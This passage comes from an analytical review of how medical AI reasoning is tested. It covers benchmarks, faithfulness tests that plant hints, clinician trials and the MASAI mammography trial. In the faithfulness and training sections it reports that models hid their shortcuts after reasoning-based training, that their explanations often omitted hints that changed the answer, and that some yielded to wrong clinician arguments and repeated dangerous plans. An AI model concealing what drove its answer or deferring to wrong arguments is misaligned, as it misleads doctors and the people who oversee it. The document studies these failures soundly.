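SCT-Bench scores agreement with experts, so a model that interpreted a fact better than the panel would lose marks. The models may also have lost some marks because of the scale. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* describes a criticism that people misunderstand the five ratings, and a proposal to use only three. With three, a model would lose nothing for choosing +2 when the panel preferred +1.

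*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that answering 0 to every question artificially raises a person's score. A developer who used these scores as a training reward might get a model that rates most facts as irrelevant whether or not they are.

Experts sometimes disagree for reasons that have little to do with medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined cases in which physicians had graded AI answers to health questions. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. A split panel may therefore mean that the question left something out. In the invented example, experts might make different assumptions about whether the man already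 had a narrowed artery in his arm.

In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgments of how urgently a patient needs care, a physician reviewed 20 highly ambiguous cases and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 10 of them, but with the panel's middle rating in only 6. The physician rated the model's description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case, including the 10 where they disagreed with its conclusion. One reviewer and 20 cases are too few to show that the model was better than the panel, but the result is a reason not to count every departure from the panel's rating as an error.

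A departure is most likely to be a mistake when nearly all the experts agree and evidence from patients supports them. For some findings, researchers can calculate a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no disease})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the finding should not change the diagnosis, even if the panel thinks it should. SCT-Bench would test reliability better if its answers came from these ratios where they exist. Many combinations of findings have no published ratio, though, and for those the panel may be the best standard available.

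### Incomplete lists of diagnoses

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases. Each case unfolds in stages, and the questions cover the differential diagnosis, tests, the final diagnosis, treatment and other clinical reasoning. The researchers plotted a model's accuracy in these five areas as the corners of a pentagon and used its area as an overall score, which they call PrIME-LLM. If the accuracies are $a_1$ to $a_5$, going round the pentagon, the score works out as

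$$\frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

Average scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, while overall accuracy ranged only from 81% to 90%. Most of the wider spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. The new score does expose uneven performance that an average hides, as Rao and colleagues argue, but only slightly. A model with 85% accuracy in every area would score 0.72, while a model with the same average but perfect accuracy in four areas and 25% in the fifth would score 0.70. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

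Of the stages tested, models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The failure rate sounds worse than it is, because a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* reports accuracy of about 75% on the same stage when partly correct responses earn some credit. The two figures are compatible, because a model that judged each of six options correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 18% of the time. The marking also treats all failures alike, so leaving out a torn aorta counts the same as adding a strained muscle.

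In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, one of the researchers, said the early list matters because it determines which tests a patient has and how quickly doctors reach the diagnosis. That is a good reason to test this stage separately. But no physicians took the test, so we don't know how often they would have matched the answer key. The researchers also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings, but models designed for reasoning still averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others.

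### Advice that could cause harm

The NOHARM test assesses what would happen if someone followed a model's advice. It uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, averaging three ratings per action. The ratings cover both harmful actions and failures to take necessary ones.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that recommendations from 31 models could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, which is the highest rate rather than the average. Specialists judged the potential harm, and no patient received the advice. The models' safety was only moderately correlated with their results on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge, so a hospital can't safely use an exam score in place of a safety test like this one.

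### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning can go unnoticed until a system moves to another hospital, as Zech and colleagues showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained neural networks on X-rays from different American institutions and found that a network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

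Knowing where an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia, because about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed it, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a system would rank a random patient with pneumonia above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. A system that knew only which of the two places an X-ray came from would score about 0.86. A network trained on X-rays from both scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

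Treatment can also leave a cue in the image. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected collapsed lungs. On the same scale, it scored 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for untreated patients, who most needed detection.

These networks wrote no explanations, so there was no reasoning to mark.

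### Changing the question

Researchers look for similar weaknesses in language models by altering exam questions. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes an experiment in which Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions and replaced the right answer in some of them with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should notice that it was no longer listed and choose the new option.

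Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) report in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that every model in Bedi's experiment became substantially less accurate, which they present as evidence that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. The drop could also mean that the new questions were harder, since choosing "none" requires confidence that every other option is wrong. Giving both versions to physicians would help separate these explanations.

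How models compare with physicians can also depend on the kind of question. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, language models did as well as physicians on factual questions about prenatal diagnosis. On questions about particular patients, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. Models led physicians by wide margins in other comparisons, but a single senior specialist is a demanding and uncertain standard.

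Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed a model's answer, and average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the stated steps often did not determine the answers. But a typical exam question contains several clues to the same disease. If a question mentioned the man's sudden pain, the pain in his back and a weak pulse in one arm, a model could use all three and still diagnose a torn aorta if any one of them were removed. The researchers acknowledge that removing single passages gives only a lower limit on their influence. The result is mildly reassuring about reliability, since real records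 often lack a fact or two.

Their further claim that removals helped more often than they harmed is misleading, because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so a few corrections produced a high rate of improvement even though its overall accuracy fell.

### Planting a hint

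A more direct test of faithfulness adds a misleading hint and checks whether the model mentions it. It works as follows:

1. The researchers ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

The faithfulness score is

$$\frac{\text{switches where the explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

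For the man with chest pain, the hint might be a note that a colleague suspects a heart attack. If the model then changes its diagnosis from a torn aorta to a heart attack but cites only the ECG and troponin, its explanation fails the test because it leaves out the note.

Afolabi and colleagues used a blunt hint, which simply told the model that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the results were as follows:

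| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Claude's greater openness did not make it more accurate, but it would have given a reader some warning. The researchers searched for mentions with software, which may have missed subtle ones. A model may also treat such a flat statement as an instruction, so the test is a poor guide to how often a colleague's tentative note would mislead it. In another experiment, making option B the correct answer in every worked example had little effect on the models' choices.

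In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions, using seven kinds of hint. Faithfulness depended heavily on the kind of hint, averaging below 10% when the hint was hidden in structured information or came from an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. It also varied between models. GPT-4o scored 20% to 30%, while QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason, scored as high as 84%. The researchers excluded o4-mini-high from this comparison because it often declined to show its reasoning.

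Reasoning models usually write a long working text before a shorter reply. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) planted false information in 1,153 questions and found that models mentioned it far more often in the working text than in the reply. They were more likely to mention a false medical claim than a bare assertion that a particular answer was right. A hospital that shows doctors only the reply may hide the best evidence that something in the record misled the model.

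Tests outside medicine have also had mixed results. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the experiment used only one type of hint. Other researchers found that explanations were often unfaithful even when nobody had planted a hint.

### What a missing hint means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A hint might lead a model to write more about the ECG, and that text might then lead it to diagnose a heart attack. The written steps would have helped produce the answer, even though they didn't mention the hint.

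They found evidence for this on general reasoning tasks. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests. When they gave the models more computation, explanations mentioned the hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. A low score on the hint test is therefore weak evidence that the rest of an explanation is invented. People's explanations are also incomplete, since experts often misjudge which facts influenced them.

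A doctor may still need to know what the explanation leaves out. If the model's diagnosis came from a colleague's guess, it isn't a second opinion, even if the rest of the explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

### Training that hides shortcuts

Feedback on reasoning steps can make this problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

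A medical developer could make the same mistake by deliberately training a model on physicians' ratings of its explanations. If physicians marked down every explanation that mentioned an irrelevant cue, such as an existing order for a scan, the model could learn to leave out the cue while still using it. Its explanations would look sounder but be less faithful to how it reached the diagnosis. Rewarding the model for giving the same diagnosis with or without the cue would be safer, because that reward doesn't depend on the explanation.

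### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers would not have to rely on a model's written explanations if they could read what happens inside it. Jack Lindsey described the progress of an Anthropic team working on this problem in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team has found it hard to explain fully how a model works, and it now favours safety research that could be useful within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main protection against unsafe behaviour.

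A similar tool might one day show that a model based its diagnosis on the order for a scan rather than on the man's pain. Researchers would have to test the tool on medical cases with planted cues, because a fluent translation of a model's activity could be wrong in the same way as a fluent explanation.

### Does better reasoning predict better accuracy?

A flawed explanation is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, though it is far from proof. In the experiment that used physicians' strategies as prompts, false logic was much more common in GPT-4's explanations for wrong answers than in those for right ones. But the physicians who marked the picture quiz found flaws in the explanations for more than a third of the right answers.

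Faithfulness seems to be a poorer guide to accuracy. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, QwQ-32B had the most faithful explanations but the lowest accuracy (78.2%), while GPT-4o had the highest accuracy (82.8%) but much less faithful explanations. The researchers describe a general trade-off between accuracy and safety, and they measure safety by combining faithfulness with resistance to hints. The correlation between accuracy and safety was −0.53, which could easily arise by chance among only seven models.

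None of these studies tested whether sound or faithful reasoning on one group of patients predicts accuracy on patients from another hospital. People who favour supervising the steps often expect this benefit, and the X-ray results make it plausible, since a system that relied on signs of disease should lose less accuracy when the hospital changes. To test this, researchers could choose several models with equal accuracy at one hospital, have physicians grade their reasoning without knowing the patients' outcomes, and check whether the models with better grades were more accurate at a second hospital. If the models weren't equally accurate at the start, a stronger model might do better on both measures.

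## Trials in which clinicians see the AI's reasoning

A flaw in an AI system's explanation can be a sign that its answer may be wrong, but this helps only if the doctor notices the flaw and acts on it. Savage and colleagues hoped physicians could use a language model's imitation of clinical reasoning to judge when to trust the model. Auditing the model can't show whether physicians succeed at this, so researchers have run trials in which clinicians diagnose patients with and without an AI's advice and explanations.

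### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

To tell whether an explanation helps, researchers need to measure how often doctors accept the AI's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Asking doctors how much they trust the system doesn't measure either of these.

Suppose a system is right in a share $p$ of cases. A doctor accepts right advice with probability $a$ and wrong advice with probability $w$, and finds the right diagnosis with probability $q$ after rejecting wrong advice. If every case has only one right diagnosis, the doctor's accuracy is

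$$pa + (1-p)(1-w)q$$

Suppose a persuasive explanation raises $a$ from 0.85 to 0.95 and $w$ from 0.3 to 0.7, and that $q$ is 0.5. The doctor's accuracy then rises from 75% to 79% if the system is right 80% of the time, but falls from 60% to 55% if the system is right half the time. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when doctors have become worse at catching the system's mistakes.

Some experiments can't show whether an explanation leads people to accept wrong advice. The pilot in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, to keep the study short, so an explanation that led people to accept any advice would have done well.

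### Physicians with and without GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases from the 1994 comparison of diagnostic programs. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references, and the other half had only the references. For each case, physicians in both groups filled in a form with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole form.

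Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so the trial excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians could read the model's reasoning and ask it questions, yet they gained little from it even though it outscored them. The researchers did not record which suggestions the physicians accepted, so it is unclear whether they rejected good advice or never obtained it. The researchers had refined their own prompt for the model, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a chatbot at most once. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for listing evidence, which a language model does quickly and at length.

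*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports better results from a later, similar trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models. Those with access to the model scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. Both groups had the training, so the trial measured the benefit of the model, not the training. These physicians had more room to improve than those in the American trial. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

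*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients also scored higher with GPT-4 than without it. None of these three trials compared advice with reasons to the same advice without reasons.

### A biased model and its heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared AI predictions with and without explanations. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

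| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline of 73.0% without AI. Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have prevented more than half of the harm or slightly increased it.

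The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The heatmap therefore contained a clue to the shortcut, but to use it, a clinician had to notice that bone was highlighted, realise that low bone density suggests old age, and conclude that the model was basing its prediction on age instead of signs of infection.

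Clinicians would have found a written reason, such as "this patient is over 80, so pneumonia is likely," easier to challenge than a heatmap. The trial is therefore better evidence against heatmaps than against written reasoning.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which heatmaps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

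### Short answers, ranked lists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how GPT-4's explanations affected the diagnoses of 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

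They then counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, or the model's first choice when it gave a ranked list. In the last two columns, the first figure in each cell is for sound explanations and the second is for flawed ones.

| Format | Gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5.0 points | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
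| Ranked list | 2.5 points | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 90.8%, 94.0% | No such cases, 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with a ranked list, but not with a short answer, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the steps as when they saw a short answer. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the steps were flawed than when they were sound, which is hard to explain if they were checking the steps.

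Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but that also removed many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

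The ranked list is the format closest to a physician's differential diagnosis, and radiologists who saw it followed wrong advice most often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. For the man with chest pain, a list of five conditions that left out a torn aorta might do more harm than a bare diagnosis of heart attack, which leaves the doctor to supply the alternatives. But the model's first choice was wrong in different cases for different formats. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without help, so a wrong diagnosis that matches the model's doesn't prove that the advice caused it.

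Well-written reasons can make errors more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which 10 readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's help. When the model gave higher-quality reasons, the odds that readers rejected a right suggestion were 0.79 times as high, and the odds that they accepted a wrong one were 1.71 times as high. If both probabilities started at 25%, the first would fall to about 21% and the second would rise to about 36%. In one case, the model mistook a benign-sounding tumour of the lung's lining for a different cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the error.

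Song's team did not assign good and bad reasons at random, and a wrong diagnosis that fits most of the findings is easy to defend and would tempt readers anyway. The result is still consistent with the concern that a physician-like explanation persuades doctors whether or not the diagnosis is right. Less expert readers, who most need help, had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion as more expert readers.

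### Physicians trained to expect errors

Hospitals could teach doctors how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

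Physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points across all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group chose to consult the model.

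As Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had been trained, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the harm. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real screening systems make far fewer errors, so these figures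 measure how suggestible readers can be, not how often the problem would occur in a hospital.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Making an AI sound more like a colleague may therefore not make doctors more likely to question it.

### When the doctor's reasoning reaches the model

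Doctors often tell an AI what they suspect before they ask for its opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the AI's answer, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. The versions differed partly in how long they reasoned.

Each version first assessed a case alone. It then reassessed the case with an expert's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, which included the right diagnosis, and separately with a misleading list that omitted it. The instructions still required the model to do its own analysis.

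On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given the expert's reasoning and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading reasoning. The loss ranged across models from zero to 29.8 points (GPT-4o). Comparing the two averages does not fairly measure how much more good reasoning helps than bad reasoning hurts, because a model could achieve the gain by copying a diagnosis from the expert's list.

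Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had graded the next steps in the misleading lists by how much harm they could do. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps in the most serious category, potential death, at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. If the emergency doctor typed that he suspected a heart attack and planned to start blood thinners, a model like GPT-4o might well return the same plan as though it were an independent conclusion.

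In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with the model. They measured how often the model switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one after hearing an argument for it, and how often it switched from the right diagnosis to a wrong one after a plausible argument.

| Model | Gave way to a right argument | Gave way to a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
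| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

These rates correspond to the doctor's two acceptance rates, except that here the AI accepts or rejects the doctor's argument. GPT-4o changed its answer almost regardless of whether the doctor was right, so its agreement was very little evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning seldom changed its answer, but it was about four times as likely to do so for a right argument as for a wrong one. Its agreement would therefore have been useful evidence, but doctors would often have failed to correct it when it was wrong.

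Adding supporting reasons to a wrong assertion had opposite effects on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of cases in which the model yielded rose from 16.5% to 45.7% for GPT-5 without extended reasoning and fell from 73.9% to 42.9% for Claude. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may have treated a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment and examined an argument more critically, but they did not test this.

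When the clinician's message began with an admission of low confidence in the reasoning, GPT-5 recovered the 10.4 points it had lost to misleading lists and kept its gains from expert lists. Lopez and colleagues also recommend that clinicians ask compliant models for an opinion before sharing their own.

Most of these exchanges were simulated, and all of the models now have newer versions. But real clinicians' reasoning had a similar effect. The researchers gave GPT-4o material from *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate with clinicians. GPT-4o and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common in 8.3% of runs, which rose to 79.4% once the researchers gave it the clinician's list.

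### The value of different mistakes

Agreement of this kind removes one of the main reasons for consulting a second party, which is that it may be right when the first is wrong. Let $e_d$ and $e_m$ be the error rates of a doctor and a model, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong about the same patient is

$$e_d e_m + \rho\sqrt{e_d(1-e_d)\,e_m(1-e_m)}$$

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* gives realistic error rates for this formula. In diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, individual physicians were 80.8% accurate and an AI was 84.7% accurate, measured against the combined opinion of at least six physicians who had reviewed each patient's X-ray.

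If the physicians' and the AI's errors were independent, both would be wrong for about 3% of patients, and someone who always knew which to believe could reach 97% accuracy. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong for about 10%. If the AI erred only on patients whom the physicians also got wrong, always choosing the better answer would be no more accurate than using the AI alone.

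An AI that closely imitated physicians would probably share more of their errors. If it had learned to treat a high troponin as proof of a heart attack, it would misdiagnose the torn aorta for the same reason the emergency doctor did, and its agreement would reassure him. Averaging several clinicians' opinions has the same weakness, because it does not remove the errors they share. This is a reason not to copy experts' steps too closely, even if the AI is as accurate as the experts. It is still a prediction, because none of these trials compared a system trained to imitate physicians with an equally accurate one that reasoned differently.

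When a doctor and an AI make different mistakes, the difference is useful only if someone can tell whose answer is better. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, and in Spitzer's experiment the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Doctors may find unfamiliar reasoning harder to assess, so they could reject more good advice from an AI that reasons differently, even though it could have more to contribute.

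One way around this is for doctors to describe what they see and for a model to reason from their descriptions. In Song's experiment, GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it read radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the older GPT-4o was right in 27% when it read the images directly. The comparison overstates the value of the descriptions because the two models differ. But the result resembles Einhorn's with biopsy slides, in which doctors supplied the observations and a formula weighed them.

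### What clinicians want explained

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that engineers tend to want an explanation of how a model works internally, which helps them fix it, while clinicians care about whether its output makes clinical sense. An explanation can therefore satisfy clinicians without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

Some clinicians may not want much explanation. The review *To explain or not to explain?* describes the view that health professionals would rather have accurate, validated information from a trustworthy source than understand how a system produced it, which is close to the position London defends on philosophical grounds. The review also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

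*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) reports interviews with 22 health professionals, 17 of whom worried about AI being wrong while appearing certain. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show in a missed examination or an uncertain voice, but that a junior might not dare to question a machine that seems confident. The experiments with less experienced readers support his concern.

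In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) argue that AI systems will earn trust by relying on the same critical symptoms as clinicians. They define an abductive explanation as a smallest set of facts about a patient that guarantees the model's decision, whatever the other facts are. For a patient with a symptom that doctors consider enough for a diagnosis, the model counts as aligned only if it gives that diagnosis and every abductive explanation of its decision includes the symptom.

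Sonna and Grastien's method rigorously checks what drives a model's decision, and they applied it to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health. But it penalises a model for having a second good reason for a diagnosis. If doctors treated sudden pain with a weak pulse in one arm as decisive, a model that could also recognise a torn aorta from the vessel's shape on a scan would fail the test. That ability would make the model useful when nobody had checked the patient's pulses. Sonna and Grastien also tested no clinicians, so they are assuming that clinicians would trust a model that relies on the same symptoms they do, and that this trust would lead to better decisions.

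When researchers have measured both, clinicians' opinions of explanations have not matched their performance with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one kind of heatmap highly for clarity and trust, but a different kind brought the neurosurgeons no significant benefit. Spitzer's radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, which would have given a hospital no reason to avoid ranked lists, even though the radiologists who saw those lists followed wrong advice at least twice as often as the others.

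## Trials with patients and systems in use

The experiments on AI explanations mostly measured what clinicians decided about stored or written cases. When hospitals use a system in ordinary care, researchers can also follow what happens to the patients. Some of the best evidence on patient outcomes comes from systems that give no reasons for their answers.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to a procedure supported by AI:

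1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 9 or less, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists see the score while they read. At the end, they turn on marks that show where the AI found something suspicious.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If the AI ranks her in the riskiest 1%, they have instructions to recall her unless the alarm is obviously false.

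*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

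| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found more cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, matter because a lone radiologist who sees a low AI score may look less carefully and miss a cancer. Sánchez describes a laboratory study in which ten British readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers.

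Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the standard one. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", although chance could explain the difference of 11 cases.

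### Why nobody had to follow the AI's steps

MASAI judged the AI by results that did not depend on a radiologist's opinion. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the cancers found at screening, and follow-up found many of those that screening missed. A computer assigned the women at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If the AI relied on a medically irrelevant cue, the counts already include any harm this did to the women in the trial. London had this kind of evidence in mind when he argued that tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

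But the evidence supports the whole procedure, not the AI alone, so a hospital that let the AI decide recalls would be using an untested system. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest group, and Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms low. They also deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping to make them more alert to high-risk images and less ready to recall women with low-risk ones.

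The result also may not hold elsewhere, because the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country. The chest X-ray networks did worse at a new hospital, which is a reason to repeat the trial in other places. The comparison with two readers does not apply to American hospitals, where radiologists do not routinely read mammograms twice (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

Trials can also miss harms that they don't measure. In colonoscopy, where AI has also done well in trials, a system that highlights growths in the bowel raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But Sánchez also describes a study of 19 Polish specialists who began using such a system routinely. After it was introduced, their detection rate when they worked without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so other changes over the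 same months may explain the drop.

### What the extra cancers mean

MASAI does not show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer than diagnoses and come later, and the trial followed women for only two years. The two groups may be hard to compare over a longer period, because many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI, and women from the standard group will then have AI-supported screening too.

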